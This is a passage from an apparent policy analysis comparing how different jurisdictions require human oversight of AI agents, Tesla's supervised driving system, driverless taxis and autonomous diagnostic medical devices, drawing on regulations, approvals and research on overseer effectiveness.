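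Japan has no comparable general duty. Under its AI Promotion Act of May 2025, the government encourages AI and asks companies to cooperate, but the Act doesn't require human oversight or provide for fines. The Japanese employer still has to follow employment and privacy law. If the developer adds an override button for Germany, it will probably leave the button in the Japanese version, where the employer may ignore it.

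None of this determines how much human control the bill-paying agent should have by default. The EU's list of high-risk uses doesn't include paying a household's electricity bill or placing an ordinary furniture order, so Article 14 would not have protected the carpenter in country B. The law is strictest about decisions that institutions make about people. Companies mostly decide for themselves how much approval a consumer's agent needs.

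EU and Korean law can also apply to companies abroad. The AI Act can cover a developer or user outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output, and Korea's Act can cover conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A company that looked only at internet addresses could therefore misjudge which law applied. For example, a recruiter ranking candidates for a job in Munich could have a US address even though the ranking would be used in Germany.

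### Whether required oversight catches mistakes

A law that requires a person to oversee an AI system doesn't ensure that the person can do it well. Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, because they often accept bad advice from algorithms and override good advice. The policies may even make matters worse, because an agency can point to the human overseer to justify using a flawed algorithm and then blame that person when the algorithm goes wrong.

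Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to show that an algorithm suited the decision, and offer evidence that the planned oversight would work, before using it. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it. For a consumer's agent, the equivalent would be for the developer to publish how many wrong payments its users catch, and only then rely on their approval as a safeguard.

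Newer evidence, including the coding experiment, mostly supports the worry. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to do harm when the AI was better. If that holds for agents, then as they improve, a person's approval will catch fewer mistakes for each one it adds.

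Results varied a lot around the averages, though, and few of the experiments resembled a homeowner checking a familiar bill. An owner who knows that last month's bill was €40 may immediately spot a charge of €400, while an agent with access to only one invoice would not. Approval also gives people a chance to change their minds.

Defenders of oversight reply that most of the failures come from badly designed jobs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough information about the system and the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. The owner of the electricity account probably has all four some of the time. The furniture shop's employee has the power to stop a cancellation, but may lack the information and the right intentions.

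Article 14 partly addresses the criticism by requiring that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a machine. But awareness alone does little for someone answering their fiftieth prompt of the day. Prompting people less often, and only about actions that are high-stakes or hard to undo, would probably help more, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have moved in that direction. Car makers face a similar problem with drivers who must watch a system that rarely fails.

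Regulators could also test oversight directly by requiring a developer to insert harmless fake errors among real requests and report how many its users caught, as the researchers did in the coding experiment. It would be wise to run such tests in each country. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. They found that a more humanlike chatbot did not raise trust everywhere, and that design choices that foster trust in one country may reduce it in another. A friendly approval prompt that keeps users alert in Brazil might lead users in Germany to approve requests without checking them, and a developer that tested it only in its home country would miss the difference.

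## Cars: one driving system under different rules for supervision

The maker of an AI agent can usually choose its approval settings without asking an authority first, but a car maker in Europe needs an authority's permission for a driving system. Cars therefore show what happens when regulators in many countries have to agree on how closely a person must supervise a machine. Tesla's SAE Level 2 driving system steers, brakes, turns and changes lanes while the driver watches. The US and Europe have different rules on how Tesla may sell the system and how fast it may go, and its name now differs between the two.

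### Permission before the sale or checks after it

In the United States, car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), checks after sales begin. No federal standard specifies how a Level 2 system must monitor its driver, so Tesla could release Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, without prior approval. If NHTSA later finds a safety defect, it can order a recall, which for software usually means an update.

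The EU uses type approval, in which a national authority must approve a vehicle or vehicle system before the maker can sell it. The maker chooses which country's authority to apply to, and an ordinary approval holds throughout the EU. The Dutch authority, RDW, issues about 50,000 approvals a year for complete vehicles and components.

Self-certification can let a dangerous product reach many drivers before the regulator has seen enough crashes to act, while type approval may delay a product that would prevent crashes. ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) quotes a Norwegian Tesla owner who told regulators that refusing approval could lead to deaths. That would be true only if supervised driving is safer than ordinary driving, and Tesla and its critics disagree about whether it is.

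### What UN Regulation 171 requires

European authorities test driver assistance against UN Regulation 171, which governments negotiated at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It covers systems that control steering and speed together while the driver remains responsible. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) describes its contents as minimum safety requirements, so a car maker may require more of drivers.

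The system must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, that their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver seems disengaged, it gives warnings, and if the driver doesn't respond, it brings the car to a stop. According to the regulation, these checks pick up physical signs and can't directly detect whether the driver's mind is wandering, and drivers are likely to supervise a system less closely as it gets better.

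The other main question is who may start a manoeuvre, such as a lane change or a turn. A car that suggests a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm it resembles an agent that asks before paying a bill. If the car changes lanes by itself while the driver watches, it is closer to an agent that pays unless stopped, though the driver may have only a second or two to object.

Governments have loosened the rules in stages. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry in a database of vehicle regulations, the first set of amendments allowed manoeuvres that the car starts and systems that omit requests to hold the wheel. A second set followed in June 2026. *Briefing* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, explains what the second set would add. The table compares both sets of amendments with what Tesla wanted.

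| Road | Rules when Tesla applied | Rules adopted in June 2026 | Tesla's request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motorway | Hands off, or manoeuvres the car starts | Both together | Both together |
| City and country roads | Hands on; the driver starts or confirms manoeuvres | Hands on; the car may start manoeuvres | Hands off; the car may start manoeuvres |

Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring but worried that the extensions would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UK and Japan asked for a pause in the work until countries had more experience with the systems already on the road.

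Traffic laws differ even between countries that share a regulation. Regulation 171 requires cars to be designed to follow national traffic rules when they start a manoeuvre themselves. But it states that full compliance may be impossible because the rules vary so much, and it relies on the driver to comply where the car doesn't. A Dutch driver on holiday in Italy therefore has to catch any mistakes the car makes about Italian road signs.

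### The exemptions Tesla asked for

Tesla's system did not fit the regulation, partly because of how it works. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), written on behalf of RDW, explains that an older system has separate parts that sense the surroundings, plan a path and act, whereas an end-to-end system is one large model that turns sensor data directly into commands for the car. Such a system can't always be held to a specific numerical limit, and repeating a test may not produce the same result.

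Article 39 of the EU's type approval regulation allows exemptions for such technology. The maker must explain why the technology is incompatible with the rules, describe how it will provide at least an equivalent level of safety, and supply test results that prove it. In Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for its application, the company lists five requests:

- On motorways, the car may start manoeuvres without asking for hands on the wheel, provided it can monitor the driver visually.
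- On other roads, it may do the same.
- It may start a manoeuvre even if the monitoring system has just warned the driver for not paying attention.
- It may exceed the regulation's limit on sideways acceleration, for example in a turn.
- In certain cases it may drive faster than the detected speed limit to match the surrounding traffic.

The third request bears most directly on human control. An inattentive driver can't veto a lane change, so a car that goes ahead anyway is briefly driving without supervision. Tesla replies that this is rare. The monitoring system had warned the driver in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America. That is still nearly 13 million lane changes, and a driver who got no warning may have been looking at the road without paying attention.

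Tesla also reports that its cars in North America had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD, depending on the type of road, than when people drove similar Teslas with active safety features such as automatic braking. The company acknowledges that this comparison doesn't prove cause and effect, because it did not adjust for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If drivers use FSD on easy trips but turn it off in snowstorms, the comparison will overstate its safety.

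### What the Dutch authority approved

RDW granted provisional approval on 10 April 2026, after more than a year and a half of testing. The approval allowed drivers in the Netherlands to take their hands off the wheel, as long as they watched the road and could take over immediately. The car monitors their eyes and whether their hands are free to take the wheel. A driver who repeatedly fails to pay attention temporarily loses access to the system.

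The authority also stressed that the US and European versions of FSD use different software and are not comparable, partly in reply to critics who pointed to American crashes. By the same reasoning, Tesla's favourable American collision rates are weak evidence about the safety of the European version.

European data therefore matter more. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a debate in the Dutch parliament in June, says the authority spent more than 3,000 hours testing the system, completed over 1,000 test runs and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. RDW's own experts checked Tesla's statistics. RDW also made Tesla report on the system's performance monthly instead of yearly.

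RDW added that nearly 40,000 cars had since driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with no relevant incidents. That is encouraging for minor failures but is almost no evidence about deaths. Dutch roads have roughly one death per 200 million vehicle kilometres, so average human drivers covering the same distance would probably have killed nobody either.

In April the authority called the system safer than other driver assistance systems. By June it was calling the system "at least as safe", which is all Article 39 requires. Both statements compare the system with other assistance systems, not with a person driving unaided.

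Outsiders can't check most of this, because RDW says the manufacturer's information is commercially sensitive. RDW's general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively." According to ETSC, Reuters later reported that Tesla had presented misleading safety data to European regulators. RDW says it did not rely only on the company's figures. Its own tests make the approval more credible, but publishing the results would persuade more people.

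### Recognition and the objections from the north

The Dutch approval was valid only in the Netherlands, but other EU countries could accept it without waiting for a joint decision, which is called recognition. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium were among the first to accept it. An Estonian official told Reuters, in a report carried by Claims Journal (2026), that speeding was a concern but that the driver remained responsible. Denmark's road authority gave much the same answer. Holding the driver responsible settles who pays the fine, but it doesn't reduce the harm to a pedestrian hit by a speeding car.

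Speeding was the most common complaint. The European version let drivers set a "speed offset" of up to 50% above the detected limit. On a 50 km/h street, that allowed 75 km/h, and a car at that speed carries 2.25 times as much energy into a collision as one at the limit. The Swedish Transport Administration wrote to the EU committee in April, urging the countries to vote against the system unless Tesla removed its ability to speed. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) argued that the function was already illegal.

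The Finnish regulator Traficom (2026) described the arguments for the speed offset. Drivers need some flexibility when the car misreads a sign and would otherwise go very slowly, and Tesla says a car that keeps strictly to the limit can disrupt traffic when others are speeding. The offset also doesn't make the car drive constantly at the higher speed. However, Traficom pointed out that the feature makes deliberate speeding possible and that speeding is very common in Finland.

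Before the Dutch approval, Jukka Juhola of Traficom asked other regulators whether Tesla was really introducing hands-free driving "on icy 80 km/h roads". Nordic officials also asked how the system would handle moose, and whether drivers could bypass the features meant to stop them from using their phones.

Traficom later examined what happens when a car suddenly loses grip. A driver whose hands are off the wheel must first take hold of it, possibly while the system is still turning it, and must watch the traffic at the same time. Because the system can react faster than a person, the driver may also have to anticipate its mistakes, which is very difficult.

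Nordic regulators had mixed views of the system. A Danish official praised the cars' performance in Copenhagen's rush hour. Traficom, the Finnish regulator, said its overall view was positive and that the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver. But it asked whether Finnish drivers could supervise the system on winding winter roads.

Under the model of spillovers, a separate floor for each country was the better choice for driving, because most of the harm stays within one country. The EU procedure instead produces one decision for all 27 members. If enough other countries vote yes, Tesla can offer the system on Finnish roads even if Finland objects that it is unsafe on ice. The same permission lets a driver cross from Belgium into France without the car turning off a feature at the border.

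In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC also complained that the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, where the member states vote, meets in private and gives safety groups no formal way to contribute. If the committee votes for Tesla's exemption, Article 40 of the same regulation obliges the European Commission to adapt the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects that to take about two years, after which any manufacturer could use the technology.

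RDW replied that it was being as transparent as type-approval law allows. This is a better answer to the complaint about Tesla's data than to the complaint about the committee, because a government can protect trade secrets and still hold a public debate on whether drivers should be allowed to take their hands off the wheel in cities.

### How the vote changed the product

For EU-wide approval, Tesla needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Even if many small countries vote yes, they don't have enough people to meet the population requirement. Germany and France have about a third of the EU's people between them, so they could block the proposal with just a couple of other countries, such as Sweden and Finland.

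This gave the two largest countries a strong bargaining position. Germany said it would support approval if Tesla changed the name and limited the speed offset to 10%, according to the Chinese news report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (凤凰网, 2026). In October, Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe but kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the US (Lambert, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, 2026). Under Regulation 171, makers should not market these systems with terms that national authorities have deemed misleading.

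On 3 November RDW approved the cut in the speed margin from 50% to 10%. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the highest setting is now 55 km/h instead of 75. The setting also returns to the speed limit by default each time the driver starts the car, so a driver who wants to go faster has to choose to do so on every trip. This should reduce speeding by people who would once have changed the setting and forgotten it.

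Tesla tightened human control too. According to Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, drivers must now hold the wheel when driving faster than 130 km/h, and the system warns inattentive drivers earlier. Dutch drivers lost a speed margin that their own authority had accepted, because Tesla needed support from Germany and France.

The member states had not voted on the system by 4 December 2026. The committee had discussed it at two meetings, and the Commission then postponed the next meeting to 15 December. By early December, twelve countries had recognised the Dutch approval, most recently Italy, and the Commission still considered further technical changes necessary. France at first opposed the system, then announced its own tests, and said on 4 December that it would vote yes, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*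 (2026).

A rejection would stop the system spreading and, after six months, end the Dutch approval and every national approval that depends on it. Countries that recognised the system early could then have to take it away from drivers who had paid for it. In November 2025, RDW said the approval would remain valid in the Netherlands and other countries could still choose to adopt it, but later accounts, which say the approval would lapse, match the EU regulation.

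### Whether drivers can supervise

All these rules depend on a person noticing when the car makes a mistake. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, tested how well 14 partly automated systems keep drivers attentive and published the results in March 2024. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor, including both Tesla systems. Some systems failed to detect when a driver's face was covered or when the driver was looking down. Tesla has changed its monitoring since then, so its ratings apply to an earlier version.

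Monitoring affects what drivers do. In another of the institute's studies, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's older Autopilot system over about a month. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, but only 16 went beyond the first stage, because drivers nearly always responded quickly. They may have become more attentive, or they may have learned the minimum they had to do to avoid further warnings. The institute's researchers leaned towards the second explanation, since drivers did other things between warnings.

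The institute and its sister organisation compared insurance claims and crash records for Nissan and BMW models and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Those systems were much simpler than Tesla's, so newer ones could do better. Automatic emergency braking, which works without taking over the driving, roughly halves the rate at which cars hit the one in front. These findings suggest that a country could get much of the safety benefit from emergency braking while the driver keeps driving.

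US investigators have found crashes in which drivers failed to supervise the driving system. In an investigation it closed in April 2024, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was reportedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. The agency linked foreseeable misuse by drivers to at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings, but crashes continued after the update, so NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall was enough.

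The crashes show that legal responsibility and a warning system did not keep every driver watching the road. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal body that investigates crashes, reached a similar view in March 2026 after two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free BlueCruise. Its head, Jennifer Homendy, said such systems are mainly for convenience, not safety. The Autopilot crash count can't be used to compare the system with ordinary driving, because it leaves out the crashes that Autopilot prevented.

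NHTSA has two further investigations into FSD itself. One covers cases where glare, fog or dirt affects the cameras and the car doesn't warn the driver. The other, which began in October 2025 with 58 reported incidents, covers traffic violations such as running red lights. The European software differs, as RDW says, but European drivers have the same limited attention as American ones.

Tesla's own tests show why supervising a driving system is hard. On fixed routes in six European cities, its cars passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests, or all but about one in 91, and had no safety-critical events. At that rate, someone who drives through one roundabout a day would see a failure about every three months, and would have to stay equally alert the whole time. The testers in the coding experiment did not stay that alert through a single session.

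### Supervising cars with nobody at the wheel

Any human control of a driverless taxi has to come from a distance. Remote staff answer the car's queries, such as whether it may go around a parked lorry, and call for help when it gets stuck, but they usually don't steer. Governments disagree about whether the law should require remote staff and how many cars one person may supervise.

| Place | Remote supervision | Cars per person |
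| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany (2021 law) | A "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the car off and approve manoeuvres | No fixed number |
| Japan (in force since 2023) | The operator must appoint a supervisor, who rides along or monitors remotely | Depends on the service; three in the first one, in the town of Eiheiji |
| China (2023 national guidelines) | A remote safety officer may replace the one on board if the city agrees | At most three |
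| California | The company must keep a communication link between the car and a remote operator | No fixed number |
| Arizona (2021 law) | None required; the car must be able to reach a safe stop by itself | No fixed number |

Germany's rule comes closest to making a car work like an AI agent that asks before acting. If a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass an obstacle, it must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and wait for the supervisor to approve it. The supervisor doesn't have to watch every car all the time. China's guidelines focus more on staffing. Arizona leaves staffing to the company but requires it to give the police a plan for dealing with its vehicles.

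The difference affects staffing costs. A company running 300 taxis in a Chinese city needs 100 remote officers on duty under the 2023 guidelines. In Arizona it could have ten on duty, or none. Waymo, the largest American operator, told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

A strict ratio of staff to cars doesn't guarantee safety. A person watching three screens where nothing happens for hours may be no more alert than a Tesla driver on an empty motorway. A person who handles requests for help from 43 cars stays busy, but if a storm or power cut stops all the cars at once, most will have to wait. A regulator could instead set a maximum waiting time for a stranded car, and test whether the company meets it on its worst day. The company could then employ fewer staff as its cars improved, without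 leaving passengers stuck in a junction.

### The UN's new rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first international rules for cars that drive themselves without supervision. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. The maker must run a safety management system, present a documented argument that the car is safe (a safety case), support that argument with simulations and road trials, and report on the cars' performance in service.

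The forum adopted these requirements in two legal forms. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* lists UN Regulation No. 185 and a global technical regulation. The UN Regulation is for countries that use type approval and accept one another's approvals under a 1958 agreement, including EU members, Japan and the UK. The global technical regulation comes under a separate agreement that also includes the US, China and Canada. Those three countries have to write the requirements into their own law and need not accept foreign approvals. American makers could therefore continue to certify their own cars.

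Connected Automated Driving expected the rules to enter into force about a month later, but that looks too early for Regulation 185. The 1958 agreement gives countries six months to object to a new regulation, so Regulation 185 will more likely take effect in early 2027. National law will still decide where driverless taxis may operate and who is liable for a crash, so the regulation alone won't put them on the streets of Paris or Osaka.

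### What the common rules settled and what stayed national

Regulation 171 sets the same basic division of work between the driver and the car wherever it applies. The driver is responsible, and the car must check that the driver is paying attention and stop if the driver doesn't respond. A manufacturer can therefore design one monitoring system for dozens of countries, and a small country gets a tested product without running its own test track.

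Countries kept control of traffic law, driver training, liability and crash investigation. They also kept a temporary choice over Tesla's exemption, and they chose differently under the same regulation and the same Dutch approval. Estonia was satisfied that the driver was responsible, while Sweden wanted the speeding function removed. They disagreed mostly about how much risk to accept, which a shared test method can't resolve.

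Something similar might work for AI agents. Governments could agree that every agent must keep a record of its actions, stop when told to and ask before doing anything irreversible, while each country chose its own default for paying bills. But agents would be harder to test than cars. RDW could drive the same car through 1,000 tests, and most of the roads it would later use already existed. An agent that can use any website meets situations that no test covers, and its maker may change the model several times while an authority is still testing the first version.

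## Medical devices: separate approvals and shared standards

Other EU countries could recognize the Dutch approval of Tesla's system, but the US and the EU have no arrangement to recognize each other's approvals of medical devices. A company that wants to sell diagnostic software in both markets needs permission from each. The US and the EU can therefore differ on how much a device may decide without a clinician.

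### The American and European routes

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most devices of moderate or high risk before they go on sale. For the riskiest, such as artificial heart valves, the maker needs premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device is safe and effective. If a device resembles one already on the market, the maker can use an easier route called 510(k) and show that the two are substantially equivalent. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device that pose a low or moderate risk.

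Even premarket approval, the strictest route, leaves gaps in the evidence. It often relies on substitute measures of success, and only a minority of makers have to run randomised, blinded trials, according to *From Registry to Reality*, a commentary on how regulators follow up high-risk devices.

In the EU, makers of all but the simplest medical devices apply to a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has designated to certify devices. The maker chooses the body and pays its fees. Once certified, the device can carry the CE mark and be sold throughout the European Economic Area.

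For years the two systems also required different proof. For example, one type of device closes a small hole in the heart to prevent strokes. In Europe, the maker had to show that the device closed the hole safely. The FDA required evidence that patients later had fewer strokes, which takes a larger and longer trial.

Neither the US nor the EU has a separate category for devices that decide without a clinician. In the US, some software that only advises clinicians falls outside device law, provided they can check the reasons for its advice and it doesn't analyse medical images. Software that replaces the clinician's judgement doesn't qualify for this exemption. The EU classes diagnostic software from IIa up to III by how much harm a wrong decision could do, whether the software advises a doctor or works alone. In both places, regulators take autonomy into account mostly through the maker's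 declared intended use. A maker that wants its device to work without a clinician has to show that it is accurate enough on its own.

### Two products that decide alone

IDx-DR checks photographs of the eyes of adults with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route on 11 April 2018. Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018) explains that the device's results need no review by a specialist, so a family doctor's practice can use it. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reads chest X-rays. It received its European certificate in 2022 as a class IIb device, the second-highest class.

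| | IDx-DR | ChestLink |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it may decide alone | That a patient has no more than mild retinopathy and can wait a year for the next test | That an X-ray shows nothing requiring action, in which case it writes the final report |
| Which cases go to a person | Patients with signs of worse disease, and those whose photographs are too poor to read | Every X-ray that it isn't confident is normal |
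| Who sees those cases | An eye specialist | A radiologist |
| Status in the other market | Certified and available in the EU | Apparently not yet authorised in the US |

Both products can close a case only when they find nothing seriously wrong. If either one flags possible disease, a person examines the patient or the image. The level of human control therefore varies from case to case within a single product, as it does for an AI agent that pays ordinary bills by itself and refers unusual ones to a person.

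This arrangement guards against false alarms better than missed cases, because a specialist can correct a false alarm but nobody looks again at a patient whom the software wrongly clears. In a trial of 900 patients that the FDA reviewed, IDx-DR detected 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others, according to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*. At those rates, if 1,000 people with diabetes took the test and 100 of them had more than mild disease, the software would refer about 87 of the 100 and miss the other 13, who would be told to come back in a year. It would also send about 95 people to a specialist unnecessarily.

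Thirteen missed cases may still be a good result if most of the 1,000 would otherwise have had no eye test that year. That argument is weaker for ChestLink, because it usually replaces a radiologist's reading. Oxipit reported 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors on more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot sites, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*. At that sensitivity, ten of every 1,000 abnormal X-rays would get a normal report, which is worse than current practice only if radiologists would have missed fewer.

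Outsiders can judge the American product more easily than ChestLink because the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind each De Novo decision. The EU requires a public summary only for implants and class III devices, and ChestLink is neither. A 2025 review, *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, found very little research on EU approvals because so few data are public.

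Hospitals can add their own safeguard. *AI Enters the Radiology Department* describes how each clinic checks ChestLink before letting it run alone. Staff first compare its reports with past X-rays, then supervise it on new ones.

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, is sold in both the United States and the European Union. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Devices for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in the European Union* lists it among 13 certified systems available in the EU in October 2025. It is not clear that ChestLink, which is certified in Europe, has been approved in the United States. Its maker, Oxipit, hoped for FDA approval when it received the European certificate. The Swedish company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, and MedTech Spectrum's *Sectra Acquires Oxipit, Advancing Autonomous AI Capabilities in Diagnostic Imaging* quotes Sectra as planning to keep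 selling the products in Europe while it seeks approvals for other markets.

The FDA authorised its autonomous device four years earlier, and the two products do different jobs, so they are not enough evidence that Europe tolerates more autonomy.

### Devices that reached Europe first

The best-known comparison of the two systems covers physical devices, not software. In *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) studied 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in the EU between 2005 and 2010. They searched public and commercial databases up to January 2016 for US approvals, safety alerts, recalls and published trials.

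| Group | Devices | With a safety alert or recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved first in the EU, including 103 never approved in the US | 232 | 62 (27%) |
| Approved first in the US | 77 | 11 (14%) |

Devices that went to the EU first had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls after the researchers adjusted for time, medical field, type of approval, company size and whether a device had EU approval only. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2) because the American group had only 11 events. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be modest or very large.

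Patients and doctors often lacked the evidence to judge these devices for themselves. Hwang and colleagues classed 75 of the devices as major innovations. The makers had published the main trial results for only 37 of these, and the publication rate five years after approval was 37%.

24x7 Magazine objected that the order of approval can't by itself make a device dangerous, and asked why a device that eventually passed both systems should be worse for having passed the European one first. Hwang and colleagues, quoted in Medical Xpress' *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* (2016), suggest that companies could introduce products in Europe earlier in development, when more faults remained. The faults would then come to light in European patients, and American patients might get an improved version.

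Companies may also have sent their riskier products to Europe because they expected difficulty getting FDA approval. In that case, part of the gap reflects differences in the products rather than in the quality of review. Adjusting for medical field does little to correct for this, since a simple bone screw and an experimental artificial joint are both orthopaedic.

The study's sample may also have widened the gap, because it included only devices with EU approval. If a company launched a device in the US, ran into problems and never took it to Europe, the study would have missed it, while devices that failed early in Europe were still included. This makes the devices launched first in the US look safer than they were.

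Weak monitoring in Europe would have had the opposite effect, because a device can't be recalled until somebody notices a fault. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a 2012 systematic review, describes a British study in which researchers asked manufacturers for details of 192 devices with safety alerts, including the clinical data behind their approval. Only four manufacturers supplied the information. If Europe missed faults that American regulators would have found, the true difference is larger than the recorded one.

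The comparison also includes only problems, not benefits. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) examined 27 heart devices and found that European approval came three to seven years before American approval. Only seven of the 27 had FDA approval at all. American patients lost years of benefit from devices that worked but avoided harm from those that didn't. According to OrthoBuzz (2016), however, the orthopaedic devices in the study by Hwang and colleagues got through the FDA faster than through the European system.

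Early approval doesn't always lead to early use, either. In an interview with TCTMD, Hwang cited research by the economist Matthew Grennan suggesting that European doctors often waited for the results of American trials before recommending a device. If so, Europeans benefited from evidence that the FDA had required, even though neither side recognised the other's approvals.

Europe's rules about evidence led to earlier access to medical devices but more recalls. The public never voted for this tradeoff, and it couldn't read the files of the private bodies that applied the rules.

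### The implant scandals and the 2017 regulation

Two scandals brought that arrangement to public attention. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of medical silicone. DePuy, a maker of artificial joints, recalled a metal hip in 2010 after too many patients needed a second operation. *The Challenges for Manufacturers of the Increased Clinical Evaluation* describes how the investigations raised doubts about approvals and about how closely notified bodies examined manufacturers.

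The two cases have different lessons. PIP committed fraud, which a review of paperwork could easily miss but an unannounced visit might have caught. The problem with the hip was inadequate evidence, and the US had the same problem. The FDA had cleared one version through the 510(k) route, without a new clinical trial, because it resembled earlier hips.

The EU replaced its old rules with the Medical Device Regulation, which was adopted in 2017 and has applied since 26 May 2021. Makers now need stronger clinical evidence, especially for implants and other high-risk devices, and must keep collecting data after sales begin. National authorities had to designate the notified bodies again under stricter conditions, and these bodies must make unannounced visits to factories. The regulation also moved much medical software into higher classes, so more of it needs a notified body's certificate. Governments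 then had to give older devices more time, in some cases until the end of 2028, partly because there were too few notified bodies to recertify them all.

The study by Hwang and colleagues covers devices approved long before these changes, so it can't show whether EU approval is still associated with more recalls.

Europe has become less attractive as a first market. In a survey published in July 2022 by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, about half of the manufacturers that answered said they were giving or would give the EU lower priority for the first approval of new devices. The association wanted the rules eased, so its members had a reason to sound discouraged. The survey also recorded plans, which companies may change once they know how long each authority will take.

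Individual launches are consistent with the survey but are weak evidence on their own. AuntMinnie's *Median gets CE marking for lung cancer screening software* reports that one AI product received its European mark after the FDA cleared it in February 2026. To establish a trend, researchers would have to repeat the comparison of approval dates for devices launched since 2021. The European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation in December 2025, so which market approves devices first could change again.

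### What regulators share

The US and the EU approve medical devices separately, but their regulators cooperate in several ways. Each form of cooperation has a different effect on how much risk a country accepts.

**Technical guidance.** Regulators from several places, including the US, the EU, Japan and Britain, write common guidance through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. In 2014 the forum published a system for sorting medical software by how ill the patient is and whether the software diagnoses or treats, guides care, or only informs it. In 2025 it published ten principles for machine learning in devices. Under one of them, developers should examine how well the clinician and the AI perform together, not only how accurate the software is. The forum's guidance binds a country only if that country writes it into its own rules.

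Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one auditing organisation inspects how a manufacturer designs, makes and monitors its devices, and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US can all use the report. Canada requires the audit for most devices, and the FDA accepts it in place of most routine inspections. A manufacturer that passes still has to get its product approved in each country.

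**Reliance on foreign approvals.** Britain left the EU but still accepts devices with the CE mark. Under rules made in 2023, devices that meet the EU's new regulation can stay on sale in Great Britain until at least mid-2030 without a second approval. The British regulator also plans to let makers use approvals from the US, Canada and Australia. In its 2024 policy statement, it proposed to exclude software, including AI, that a foreign regulator had approved because it was similar to an existing product.

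ChestLink shows how much these arrangements differ. Suppose it reports ten of every 1,000 abnormal X-rays as normal. Shared guidance can set out how every country should measure that figure, and a shared audit can confirm that the company tracks errors and that hospitals receive the version it tested. Neither determines whether ten missed cases are acceptable in exchange for quicker reports. When Britain accepts the EU certificate, it also accepts the notified body's judgment on whether that trade-off is acceptable.

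A regulator that relies on another country's approval therefore also accepts the tolerance for risk of that country's public, as happened when the Dutch approval of Tesla's system was recognized elsewhere. Shared guidance and audits mostly provide methods and facts. The distinction isn't perfect, because a common standard can include a pass mark, and whoever sets it decides how many errors to allow.

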